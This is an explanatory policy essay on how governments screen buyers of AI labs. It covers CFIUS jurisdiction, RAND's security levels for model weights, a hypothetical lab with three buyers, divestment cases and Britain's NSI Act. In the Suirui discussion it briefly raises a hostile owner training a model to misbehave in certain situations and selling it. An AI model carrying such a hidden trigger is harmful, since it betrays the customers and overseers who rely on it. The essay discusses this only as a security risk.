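# Screening AI lab buyers by nationality or by security: domestic, distressed and allied-country acquirers

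## What a buyer of an AI lab obtains and what investment screening asks

Investment screening is a government's review of investments in companies whose work bears on national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, conducts this review. The President created the committee in 1975. Congress wrote the power to review foreign takeovers into law in 1988 and extended it to some smaller investments in 2018. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it on binding conditions (a mitigation agreement), or recommend that the President block or undo it. It reviews only foreign acquirers, so the American system screens by nationality.

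Critics think this system is a poor fit for developers of advanced AI (AI labs). A lab's most valuable asset is a computer file, which an owner can lose through carelessness as well as disloyalty. The critics worry about US buyers with weak security, buyers who acquire a lab's assets in a bankruptcy sale, and owners from allied countries who guard the file poorly. Some want the government to review every buyer. Others would impose security duties on whoever holds the file, whether or not a sale takes place. Defenders of the current system reply that a buyer's ties to a hostile state are the right thing to test for. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a buyer of a lab gets and how CFIUS decides whether it has jurisdiction over a sale.

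### What changes hands

A large language model is a set of arithmetic operations that use learned numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on an enormous quantity of text and other data until the model's output is useful, so nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in them. A study of how to protect weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate. It lists thousands of years of processor time, the training data and the developer's own improvements to the method among what goes into the weights. It also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

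Using the finished weights costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The thief needs no training data or research staff, and the copy performs as well as the original.

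A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use the model more freely than a paying customer can. Customers normally reach it through an online interface, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. The developer has no such control over someone who holds the weights. That person can also remove the safety training added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights. Still, a copy is only nearly as useful as the original, because it doesn't come with the lab's next model, its customers, or the chips to serve millions of people at once.

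Theft of this kind is also hard to reverse. The owner still has the original file, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Once a developer publishes its weights, guarding individual copies serves no purpose, so the dispute about buyers concerns labs that keep their weights closed.

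A buyer of the whole company gets the weights, source code, training data, records of past experiments and training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge of these methods as scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Much of this knowledge therefore arrives with the staff, and leaves with them if they resign after the sale. The buyer also takes over administrator accounts, passwords and the encryption keys that make stored weights readable.

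The buyer also obtains copies of the model's weights, which may be spread across many places. RAND distinguished five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: the training run, the research environment, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Some copies sit in cloud companies' data centres, where the buyer acquires an account and a contract but not the machines. Thiergart mentioned that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An attacker will go for the worst-protected copy, and a new owner can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

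Finally, the buyer sets the lab's security budget and access rules, and decides whether the security team can overrule the people who want to ship a product. A sale can therefore change how safe the weights are even if no files are moved.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each level should stop.

| Level | Attack that the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
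|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
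| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 the lab keeps weights only on servers, never on personal devices. At SL3 authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab adds a programme against insider threats. From SL4 upwards the measures make work much slower and less convenient, and the lab has to put preventing leaks above its other goals. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for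 data centres.

The scale is rough, and RAND offered it as a guide for security teams, explicitly not as a compliance regime. The 32 experts its researchers interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels that worry governments most are therefore the least settled. The scale does at least define "weak security" in a way that doesn't depend on nationality.

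A lab's security measures are a poor guide to its owner's intentions. A lab can lock out criminals and watch its own engineers, but an owner who wants to give the weights to someone else has the authority to approve the transfer. RAND's list of threats includes this danger. For example, an investor may press a lab into a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the weights, and the lab may never realise that this was the purpose. RAND's measures for Security Level 4 (SL4) therefore include vetting investors.

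The dispute over buyers concerns whether an owner would hand over the weights and whether it could keep them from being taken. The first depends on the owner's loyalty, its motives and what a foreign government can compel it to do. The second depends on security competence, which is the ability to prevent theft or leakage of the weights, whatever the owner's loyalties. A company that works for a hostile state may have superb security and still pass everything to its government, while a patriotic company may leave the weights on a badly configured server.

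The two questions aren't wholly separate, because the owner's country can affect the answer to both. RAND warned that labs will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations on their own soil, since the attacker there may have the law and the police on its side. But knowing that an owner is American or Canadian doesn't help establish whether it keeps its software up to date.

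### The steps of CFIUS's jurisdiction

Even if a sale looks dangerous, CFIUS can review it only if the deal meets a series of definitions, beginning with the definition of the acquirer.

The acquirer must be a foreign person. The rule, as reprinted by the legal publisher FindLaw, defines this as any foreign national, foreign government or foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. A company organised and active in the United States is therefore a foreign person if a foreign company controls it, while a company that operates only abroad is not one if US nationals own and control it all the way up the chain. The company abroad is not a foreign person because the definition of "foreign entity", which CustomsMobile's *Foreign entity* (2020) page reproduces, excludes any firm that can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. Such a firm is still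 a foreign person if a single foreign shareholder controls it.

Next, the target must be a US business. The definition, on CustomsMobile's *U.S. business* page, covers any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it. A lab with American customers will nearly always qualify, and a foreign lab may qualify through a US branch or subsidiary.

A buyer may want a lab's weights and code without the company, so purchases of assets need more care. The rule extends to foreign control of part of an entity or of assets, as CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* page shows. According to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, CFIUS may also treat a collection of assets, such as contracts and intellectual property, as a US business. The guide adds that a foreign lender can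 come under CFIUS's jurisdiction if an imminent default would give it actual control of collateral that amounts to such a business. It is less clear whether a copy of some weights, with no staff, customers or contracts attached, would count as a business. The firm generally advises assuming that CFIUS has jurisdiction in close cases, since the committee makes the first decision about its own jurisdiction and courts defer to it.

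The deal must also give the foreign person control, which the law defines much more broadly than everyday usage does. eCFR's *Control*, in the government's online code of regulations, defines it as the power to determine important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. These matters include the sale of principal assets, the company's policies on non-public technical information, and the hiring and firing of employees with access to sensitive technology. At an AI lab, these decisions determine how safe the weights are.

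A foreign investor can have control without owning a majority of the shares. In one of the rule's examples, a foreign investor with 9 percent of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives has control. In another, a foreign fund that buys 7 percent of the voting shares has control because it can terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 13 percent, one seat on a board of seven and only the usual protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

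CFIUS can review a foreign investment that does not bring control if the target deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gains access to important non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. These rights matter when a foreign company buys a small stake in a lab. They matter less in a takeover, because CFIUS can review foreign control of any US business, with or without sensitive technology, as the Treasury Department explained when it proposed the current rules in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019).

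The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* draws on other lists, mainly those that restrict exports of military and dual-use goods, and does not mention AI models. A lab's status can therefore change when an export rule changes. A lab with a popular chatbot might still be subject to screening because of the personal data it holds.

The last step is whether the parties must file. Usually they need not: filing is voluntary, and companies do it because a cleared deal normally stays cleared, whereas CFIUS can open a review of an unfiled one years later and may force the buyer to sell. Filing becomes compulsory, at least 30 days before closing, in two situations that both involve a sensitive business of the kind just described:

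- a foreign person takes 25 percent or more of the votes in the business, and a foreign government holds 49 percent or more of the votes in that foreign person;
- the business works on a critical technology that it could not export to the buyer, or to a holder of 25 percent or more of the buyer, without US government authorisation.

The penalty for failing to file can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, estimates that a full notice will add three and a half to five months to a deal.

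Under the export test, the same technology can require a filing when the buyer comes from one country and none when the buyer comes from another. Until 2020, the duty to file in technology deals depended on which industries the target's technology was connected to. An amendment that year, published on GovInfo, made it depend on whether the target would need authorisation to export its technology to the buyer or the buyer's owners. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties determine this from a company's principal place of business or an individual's nationality. Nationality therefore helps determine whether a filing is mandatory, as well as determining whether a buyer is subject to CFIUS review at all.

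None of this applies if the acquirer is not a foreign person. The parties have nothing to file with CFIUS, which has no authority to review the deal or demand a mitigation agreement. Antitrust officials may still examine a large domestic merger, but they ask whether it would harm competition. A buyer that has never sold an AI product and does not know how to protect one could look harmless to them because the purchase removes no competitor from the market.

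### Three buyers for one lab

Halden, an invented US lab, has one advanced model, whose weights it keeps closed and protects at SL3. Three companies might buy Halden. None of them has ties to a hostile state or would knowingly give the weights away.

Ridgeway is an American retail chain, owned and controlled by US nationals, that wants Halden's model for its own business. It plans to move the weights onto its corporate network, which is secured to SL1.

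Cask Street is an American investment fund that bids for Halden's weights, code and cloud contracts only after Halden has gone bankrupt. It doesn't offer to keep the staff, and it has no security team of its own.

Laurentide is a Canadian software company with no government shareholders. It wants to buy all of Halden's shares and run the lab from Montreal, with security at SL1.

| Step | Ridgeway | Cask Street | Laurentide |
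|---|---|---|---|
| Is the acquirer a foreign person? | No | No, unless a foreign investor controls the fund | Yes |
| Is the target a US business? | Yes | Probably, if the assets amount to a business | Yes |
| Does the acquirer gain control? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the parties file? | No | No | Not if Laurentide qualifies as an excepted investor |
| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No | No | Yes |

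Ridgeway and Laurentide would protect the weights equally badly, but CFIUS could review only Laurentide's purchase. If a Dutch family held a controlling stake in Ridgeway, CFIUS could review Ridgeway's purchase too, even though the same people would be running the same servers.

Whether Cask Street is a foreign person depends on the terms on which it raised its money. In an investment fund, a general partner usually makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the capital. In an example from the regulations, a general partner with 2 percent of a fund and sole authority over it is the only one with control, even though two limited partners own 49 percent each. If the limited partners can veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on the boards of its companies, they have control too. A foreign limited partner with such powers would make Cask Street a foreign person,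 and its bid for Halden's assets would then be open to review. The bankruptcy does not affect whether Cask Street is a foreign person.

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are the four countries whose investors can avoid the duty to file if they meet certain conditions, but CFIUS can still review their takeovers. Laurentide, which is Canadian, might therefore close the purchase without telling CFIUS and risk a review afterwards. None of the steps in the table measures the buyer's security. If CFIUS considers how Laurentide would protect the weights, it does so later, in its risk analysis of deals within its jurisdiction, which Ridgeway's purchase never reaches.

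## The case for screening buyers by nationality

Under the current rules, Ridgeway, the hypothetical American retail chain, could buy an AI lab and move the lab's model weights onto an insecure network without any review by CFIUS. Supporters of nationality-based screening accept this result because they think investment screening is meant to stop foreign powers from gaining American technology, or influence over it, by buying the company that has it. They grant that an American owner with poor security may be a problem, but think other laws should address it.

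Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* that the committee addresses the risks of certain foreign investments, "in turn allowing beneficial foreign investment to drive U.S. economic growth". On this view, a review with a narrow purpose helps keep the rest of the economy open to foreign money.

There are four arguments for screening buyers by nationality. An owner who works for a hostile state would already have access to the lab's technology and would not need to steal it. Before a sale, officials can check who owns a buyer more easily than they can predict how good its security will be. Reviewing only foreign buyers costs less than reviewing all of them and keeps politics out of domestic business. An American owner is also subject to American courts and has a reason to protect what it paid for.

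### Fifty years of wider powers over foreign buyers

CFIUS has gained a great deal of power since 1975, all of it over foreign buyers. Before the 1988 law, it essentially observed foreign investment, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50*. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the committee took a broader view of national security. The 2018 reform, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, brought more resources and strengthened the Treasury's search for deals that the parties had not filed.

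The law includes a list of factors for the committee to consider, which CFIUS reprints in its annual report for 2025. Some of them concern the business for sale, such as the effect on critical technologies. Others concern the buyer's government and country:

- whether a foreign government controls the deal;
- how well the country keeps to agreements against the spread of weapons;
- its record of cooperation with the United States against terrorism;
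- the chance that technology with military uses will pass through it to somewhere else.

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, distinguishes more sharply between allied and adversary investors. According to Kirkland & Ellis, it directs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to restrict investment from adversary countries in strategic industries, and to make investing easier for allied investors who keep a verifiable distance from those adversaries. The Treasury has since started a pilot programme that collects information about investors before they propose a deal.

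Officials apply the same approach to AI. Pilkerton told a conference in June 2026 that "AI is no different for us," according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. He said the committee wants to know whether someone could turn the technology into a weapon and what military uses it might have alongside its civilian ones.

Still, nationality does not settle a case. The Treasury says that CFIUS weighs the threat, vulnerability and consequences of each deal, and that its decision on one deal is not a general position on the countries involved. Once a deal is within CFIUS's jurisdiction, the buyer's ties affect how threatening officials consider it.

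### Access that comes with ownership

The owner of a lab can authorise any transfer of its weights and replace anyone who refuses to carry it out. Even a lab that reached SL5 would therefore have no technical defence against a state that had bought it.

The most recent presidential order was based on this kind of access. In April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the digital chip business of EMCORE, a New Jersey company. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell it. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* cited the risk of potential access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and of the possible diversion of its chips away from the United States, but didn't accuse HieFo of stealing anything.

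The White House order *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* shows how hard it is to shut out an owner. HieFo had 180 days to sell. Until then, it could not give outsiders access to the business's facilities, computer systems or unpublished technical information unless CFIUS agreed. The ban did not cover HieFo's own personnel, who would presumably have to keep the business running.

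Suirui, a Chinese group, bought the Californian company Jupiter Systems through a Hong Kong subsidiary in February 2020. Jupiter makes video technology that US government agencies use. In July 2025, more than five years after the purchase, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell the company and to destroy or transfer any of Jupiter's intellectual property and unpublished source code that it held, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). An order to destroy files comes late after so long, and it would be nearly useless for model weights, because an inspector can confirm that known copies were deleted but cannot prove that no others exist.

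According to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement On The President’s Decision Prohibiting The Acquisition By Suirui Group* (2025), CFIUS was worried about someone compromising Jupiter's products rather than about theft. Customers use those products in military settings and critical infrastructure. Even if an AI lab's weights were perfectly protected, a hostile owner could do something similar by training a model to behave badly in certain situations and then selling it to American customers.

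The government can take away some of an owner's access. CFIUS may let a deal proceed on condition that a foreign parent gives its governance rights to an approved proxy or limits its communication with the American business. The lab's own security staff can't impose such terms on their employer, so someone with authority over the sale has to. This is a good reason to review buyers who may be hostile, but supporters need their other arguments to justify exempting other buyers.

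### Checking a buyer before closing

Officials have to judge a buyer before it takes over. To check its nationality, they can ask for its shareholder register and fund agreements, look up the citizenship of the people who control it, and find out how much of it a government owns. Its security is harder to judge. The experts RAND interviewed couldn't agree on what the two highest levels of protection require, and a buyer that doesn't have the model weights yet can only show inspectors its existing network and plans.

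A buyer's security can also get worse after the sale without any event that would alert the government. CFIUS can review the deal if an American owner later sells the lab to a foreign company, but it has no transaction to review if the owner dismisses half the security team.

These points are fair, but nationality is harder to establish than they suggest. HieFo was a Delaware company, and it filed its purchase of the EMCORE business with CFIUS only after a CFIUS team that looks for unfiled deals had investigated the purchase. A company's ties can also change without a sale, for example when it borrows from a state bank or comes to depend on customers in a hostile country. Some security failures, by contrast, are easy to find. An auditor can check whether researchers keep weights on their laptops, a practice that RAND's scale rules out at SL2 and above.

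Officials want to know whether the owner would hand over the weights, and no register records that. Citizenship and state shareholdings are only evidence about it, just as a clean audit is only evidence about future security. Supporters of nationality screening are right that a one-off check before closing suits ownership better than security. That is a reason not to add a security test to a one-off review, but a much weaker reason not to check security every year.

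### China's decision on Manus

China has also judged the sale of an AI company by nationality, when the buyer was American. In March 2025 the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research and coding. By June the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut its staff in China and stopped serving Chinese users, according to ECNS's *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026), a commentary published by a Chinese state news site. In December Meta announced it would buy Manus for about $2 billion.

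Meta's acquisition of Manus closed early in 2026, while Chinese regulators were examining it. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April China's economic planning agency prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", the Associated Press reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

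Meta complied with China's order to reverse the deal, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

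The ECNS commentary, which is not an official statement of reasons, defended the ban on the grounds that Chinese engineers had done most of Manus's early research in China. It argued that regulators should put substance over form, so Manus's move to Singapore made no difference. Its objection was that Chinese technology and the people who understood it had come under American control, which better security at Meta would not have changed.

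So the United States is not alone in treating foreign ownership as a danger in itself, and American supporters of screening by nationality can fairly point to that. But the case also shows weaknesses in the approach. To call the sale a loss to China, the commentary first had to explain why a company headquartered in Singapore was still Chinese. The order also came after Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its own products, and Meta's engineers will keep what they learned even if the purchase is cancelled. The Decoder reported that a person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* it was partly a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

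### The cost of a wider review

CFIUS published its figures for 2025 in August 2026. They show how much work the committee already does for foreign buyers alone.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Filed transactions that CFIUS reviewed or assessed | 347 |
| of which full notices | 207 |
| of which short declarations | 140 |
| Notices that went on to a second-stage investigation | 114 |
| Possible unfiled deals that CFIUS identified | Thousands |
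| Unfiled deals that it investigated | 90 |
| Unfiled deals on which the Treasury opened official inquiries | 62 |
| Unfiled deals for which CFIUS requested a filing | 9 |
| Presidential prohibitions | 2 |

The 347 filings include some deals more than once, because parties may withdraw a notice and file it again, or follow a declaration with a full notice. An article in the National Law Review adjusted for this and counted about 274 separate deals. CFIUS cleared 67 percent of covered transactions in the first stage.

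The committee counts the two prohibitions by the year the parties filed, so they are probably the Jupiter and EMCORE cases, although the President signed the EMCORE order in January 2026. Kirkland & Ellis counts by the date of the order and gets Jupiter and U.S. Steel instead.

Supporters can argue from these numbers that the narrow test makes the system workable. Officials can set aside a deal as soon as they see that Americans control the buyer. If CFIUS covered domestic buyers too, officials would have to examine each of them. The committee is already short of staff, and gaps in government funding during 2025 and 2026 paused the deadlines on its open cases for more than 120 days in total. If its remit were wider, a budget dispute in Congress could delay the sale of one American company to another.

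This is a strong objection to reviewing every domestic merger, but protecting model weights hardly requires that. Few companies develop advanced AI, and a rule that covered only their sales would add very little to a caseload of 347. CFIUS also already reviews many filings from friendly countries. Investors from Japan made the most filings in 2025, with 41, followed by China with 38 and Germany with 26, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. If CFIUS can review dozens of Japanese purchases a year, it could probably handle the occasional American purchase of an AI lab.

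The worry about political interference is harder to answer. The President decides whether to prohibit a deal, and Kirkland & Ellis note that courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. In 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel. After the change of president, CFIUS reviewed the deal again and accepted it with a mitigation agreement, although the buyer's nationality had not changed. The agreement did add new conditions, and Kirkland & Ellis warn against treating the case as typical, but it shows how much discretion the system allows.

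If the same power covered domestic buyers, a President could decide which Americans may own an AI lab. He might block a political opponent's purchase or approve a friend's, citing national security in both cases, and a judge would be unlikely to overrule him. This danger would exist even if the review covered only a few sales a year. Anyone who wants to include domestic buyers would have to say what limits the President's choice.

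### What an American owner stands to lose

American law treats investment review as a last resort. CFIUS can close a case when other laws deal adequately with the security concern, and in the EMCORE order President Trump judged that they did not. Supporters of screening by nationality think other laws are usually enough for an American owner. Prosecutors can charge an executive who sells secrets to a foreign government, courts can give orders to a company whose managers and servers are in the country, and export controls can restrict what it sends abroad.

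An order to sell can be hard to enforce when the owner is abroad. Suirui didn't comply with the order to sell Jupiter, so the Justice Department had to sue. A federal court in Washington has granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward, so foreign owners are not wholly out of reach. But Jupiter is an American company, and an order about copies of files on servers in China would be much harder to enforce.

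The legal argument is strongest against deliberate betrayal, because criminal law and export controls mostly deal with people who knowingly take or send technology. A company that loses its weights to a hacker is normally the victim of the crime, however careless it was. To argue that owners won't be careless, supporters of nationality screening rely on self-interest, saying that a buyer that has spent billions on a lab will surely want to protect it.

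Ridgeway has a financial reason to protect Halden's weights, but only up to a point. Suppose that a theft would cost Ridgeway $300 million in lost business, and that spending $40 million on better security would cut the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. The improvement would save Ridgeway an expected $30 million, which is less than it would cost. Now suppose that criminals would also use the stolen model to do $1.2 billion of damage to other people. The improvement would then reduce total expected losses by $150 million, but Ridgeway would still have no financial reason to pay for it, because most of the benefit would go to others. Economists call the damage to others an externality.

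The same reasoning works without the invented numbers. Let *s* be the owner's spending on security, *p*(*s*) the probability of theft at that level of spending, *V* the owner's loss from a theft and *H* the harm to everyone else. The owner chooses *s* to minimise

*s* + *p*(*s*)*V*,

while the best choice for society as a whole would minimise

*s* + *p*(*s*)(*V* + *H*).

If each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, the owner stops spending when one more dollar would save it one dollar in expected losses. That dollar would still save society (*V* + *H*)/*V* dollars, which in Ridgeway's case is 1,500/300, or five dollars. Nobody has reliable figures for *V* or *H*, but the owner will spend too little whenever *H* is above zero and the owner doesn't have to pay for that harm.

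*V* may also be much smaller than the price of the lab, because after a theft the owner still has its weights, staff and customers. A rival company that stole the model might take some of those customers, but an intelligence service that wanted it for its own hackers would not. The owner therefore has the least commercial reason to guard against the thieves whom governments fear most. Lawsuits, a damaged reputation and the loss of government contracts would raise *V*, though probably not as high as the public harm from a very dangerous model.

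Supporters of nationality-based screening can accept all of this and still oppose a wider investment review. The gap between private and public losses exists at every lab, even one that is never sold, and a review of buyers would cover security only when a lab changed hands. They would instead favor a security law that applies to every owner at all times. CFIUS could then leave poor security to that law and concentrate on foreign control.

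This is a good reply, but it makes their position depend on a law that CFIUS doesn't administer. If no such law applied to Ridgeway, a hostile state that could never get permission to buy Halden might steal the weights from Ridgeway's network.

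## The case for reviewing every buyer, domestic ones included

If a hostile state's hackers copied Halden's weights from Ridgeway's network, the state would have the same file it could have got by buying Halden. People who want every buyer reviewed start from this point. Few of them have written about AI developers in particular, so the case has to draw on security research such as RAND's and on countries that already review domestic buyers, with the United Kingdom as the main example.

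### From theft to a review of domestic buyers

The argument has three premises:

1. The government wants to keep a lab's weights away from people who would do serious harm with them.
2. Someone who steals the weights from a loyal owner can do as much harm with them as someone who gets them from a disloyal owner.
3. A review that covers only foreign buyers never examines how a loyal domestic buyer would protect the weights.

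If the government reviews only foreign buyers, weights could still reach dangerous people through a domestic buyer that can't keep the weights secure. Supporters conclude that the government should review domestic buyers as well.

The second premise is true of the file but not of what else a buyer gets. A state that bought Halden would also get its next model and could tamper with its products, while a thief gets one model that slowly goes out of date. So the premise shows that theft from a careless owner is a serious danger, but not that a careless owner is as bad as a hostile one.

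The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the premises: that officials can recognise poor security and do something about it, and that a sale is a good time to try.

The timing is easier to defend. A sale changes who sets the lab's security budget and may change where the files are kept. The buyer also needs the government's permission then, so it has a reason to accept conditions. For example, officials could let Ridgeway buy Halden only if the weights stay on Halden's servers, which are secured to SL3. If they waited until Ridgeway had copied the weights to its corporate network, someone might steal them before officials acted, and no order could reverse the theft.

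Whether officials would recognise poor security and act on it is harder to establish. British practice provides some evidence.

### How British law reaches domestic buyers

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* took effect in January 2022. A minister who reasonably suspects that a deal may put national security at risk can "call in" the deal for a full national security assessment. The minister can then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it. The Act defines the acquirer as the person who gains control, whatever that person's nationality.

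A buyer gains control of a company when its stake or voting share rises above 25 percent, rises above 50 percent or reaches 75 percent. It also gains control if it can pass or block the company's resolutions or materially influence the company's policy.

The Act covers assets as well as companies. An asset can be any idea, information or technique with economic value, and the Act's examples include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights are not among the examples, but a file that cost millions to produce is plainly information with economic value. British officials therefore don't have to decide whether a copy of the weights alone counts as a business, as CFIUS might have to. They need only show that the buyer gained a right to use the asset, or direct its use, to a greater extent than before.

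Some buyers in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, have to notify the government and wait for approval, according to the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024). If they complete a deal without approval, it is legally void. The duty does not apply to buyers who acquire only assets or gain no more than material influence over a company. The minister can still call in their deals, but has to do so within six months of learning about a completed deal and within five years of its completion.

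If Halden were a British lab, Ridgeway and Laurentide would both have to notify the government before buying it. Cask Street would not, because it wants only the weights, code and cloud contracts. The government could call in all three deals for review.

Britain could even review some deals between American companies. The Act covers foreign companies that do business in the UK or supply people there, so if the American Halden had British customers, a British minister could in principle call in Ridgeway's purchase of it, which CFIUS has no power to review. The minister would need to suspect a risk to British national security, and an order against two American companies might be hard to enforce.

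The exemption for asset purchases is the weakest part of this system for AI, because a buyer can buy a model's weights without buying the company. From January 2022 to March 2024, the government called in 14 deals that nobody had notified. Nine were asset purchases, and none of the 14 concerned AI. The UK Government acknowledged that figures like these can't include deals it never heard about. Ministers could easily close this gap by adding model weights to the duty to notify, since the Act already lets them extend that duty to chosen kinds of asset.

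### Target, acquirer and control

A minister may not call in any deal until the government has published a statement of how it expects to use the power. The current statement, the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), describes three kinds of risk:

- **Target risk** depends on what the company or asset does, or could do, that might threaten national security.
- **Acquirer risk** depends on the buyer's characteristics, including its past behaviour, its intentions, its capabilities and its ties to hostile states or organisations.
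- **Control risk** depends on how much power the buyer gains over the company or asset.

Officials consider the buyer, the target and the degree of control together. They may assess a deal even when the buyer has a clean record if the target is sensitive enough, and may not assess one involving a buyer with worrying ties if that buyer gains little control.

The statement covers careless domestic buyers, warning that national security may be at risk when "a UK company with poor information security" buys a sensitive part of a business. It also lists the buyer's "security capabilities" among the characteristics that officials consider, though that phrase could refer to the buyer's business in the security industry as well as to its own defences. The warning about poor information security is much clearer and fits Ridgeway almost exactly.

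In one of the statement's examples, a UK investor is buying 49 percent of a British start-up whose AI technology could have military uses. The target risk is high and the acquirer risk is probably low, although the investor's complicated fund structure hides its ultimate owners. The minister might call in the deal, and officials might examine the start-up's security processes and governance. The example doesn't mention the investor's own security, which would matter more if the investor planned to take over the start-up's systems.

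The buyer's nationality is still part of the assessment. The Cabinet Office promises not to judge a buyer solely on its country of origin, but officials look at the buyer's ties to hostile states and at whether a foreign government could compel it to share data. CFIUS asks the same questions about loyalty, but in the UK domestic buyers have to answer them too.

Investors have objected to the breadth of the test. The BVCA, a trade body for British private equity and venture capital, argued that a sensitive target alone should not be enough. It wanted the government to explain how a deal could threaten national security if neither the buyer nor its degree of control posed a risk. This objection is reasonable when a passive fund takes a minority stake, because the investment would not change how the company protects its secrets. It is much weaker for a buyer such as Ridgeway, which would gain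 complete control and whose poor security is itself an acquirer risk.

### Who gets called in

The government's fifth annual report on the NSI Act shows that it received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals and issued nine binding final orders in the year to 31 March 2026. Eight of the orders allowed the deal on conditions and one blocked it, according to the law firm Katten (2026). Officials found six of the 60 deals, none of which had been notified, by monitoring the market, according to Bristows (2026), another law firm.

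The figures by nationality come from two more law-firm summaries, Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Linklaters' *It’s that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage, 2025–26 | All deals | With a UK-linked acquirer | With a China-linked acquirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted notifications | 1,242 | 72% | 2% |
| Deals called in | 60 | 52% | 30% |
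| Cleared after call-in | 44 | 57% | 32% |
| Final orders | 9 | 5 | 3 |

One deal can count under several countries. The nine final orders have at least twelve country links: five to the UK, three to China, and two each to the United States and Germany. An acquirer counted as British may also have foreign owners, and CFIUS would treat an American company with such owners as a foreign person. The 52 percent therefore can't be read as the share of call-ins in which every owner was British.

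Even so, the table shows that officials were roughly twenty times as likely to call in a notified deal with a Chinese link as one with a British link. The exact ratio is uncertain because the percentages are rounded and the call-ins include the six deals that nobody notified.

The difference largely disappears after the call-in. Going by the percentages, the government cleared about 25 UK-linked deals and issued final orders on five, and it cleared about 14 China-linked deals and issued final orders on three. In both groups, it cleared about five out of six of these deals. The numbers are tiny and some deals appear in both groups, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it suggests that a link to China affects whether officials open an assessment more than whether the assessment ends in an order.

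British officials can examine any buyer, but they still give far more attention to those with ties to a rival state. This lends some support to nationality-based screening. If experienced officials sort buyers by origin even when the law doesn't require it, a law that does require it must be more reasonable than its critics suggest.

Supporters of a wider review can answer that giving domestic buyers less scrutiny is different from exempting them. A British buyer is less likely to face an assessment in Britain, but officials can open one if they have concerns, whereas CFIUS cannot review an American buyer at all. This is a good answer legally. It would be stronger if officials had used the power against buyers with weak security, but the published orders only partly show that they have.

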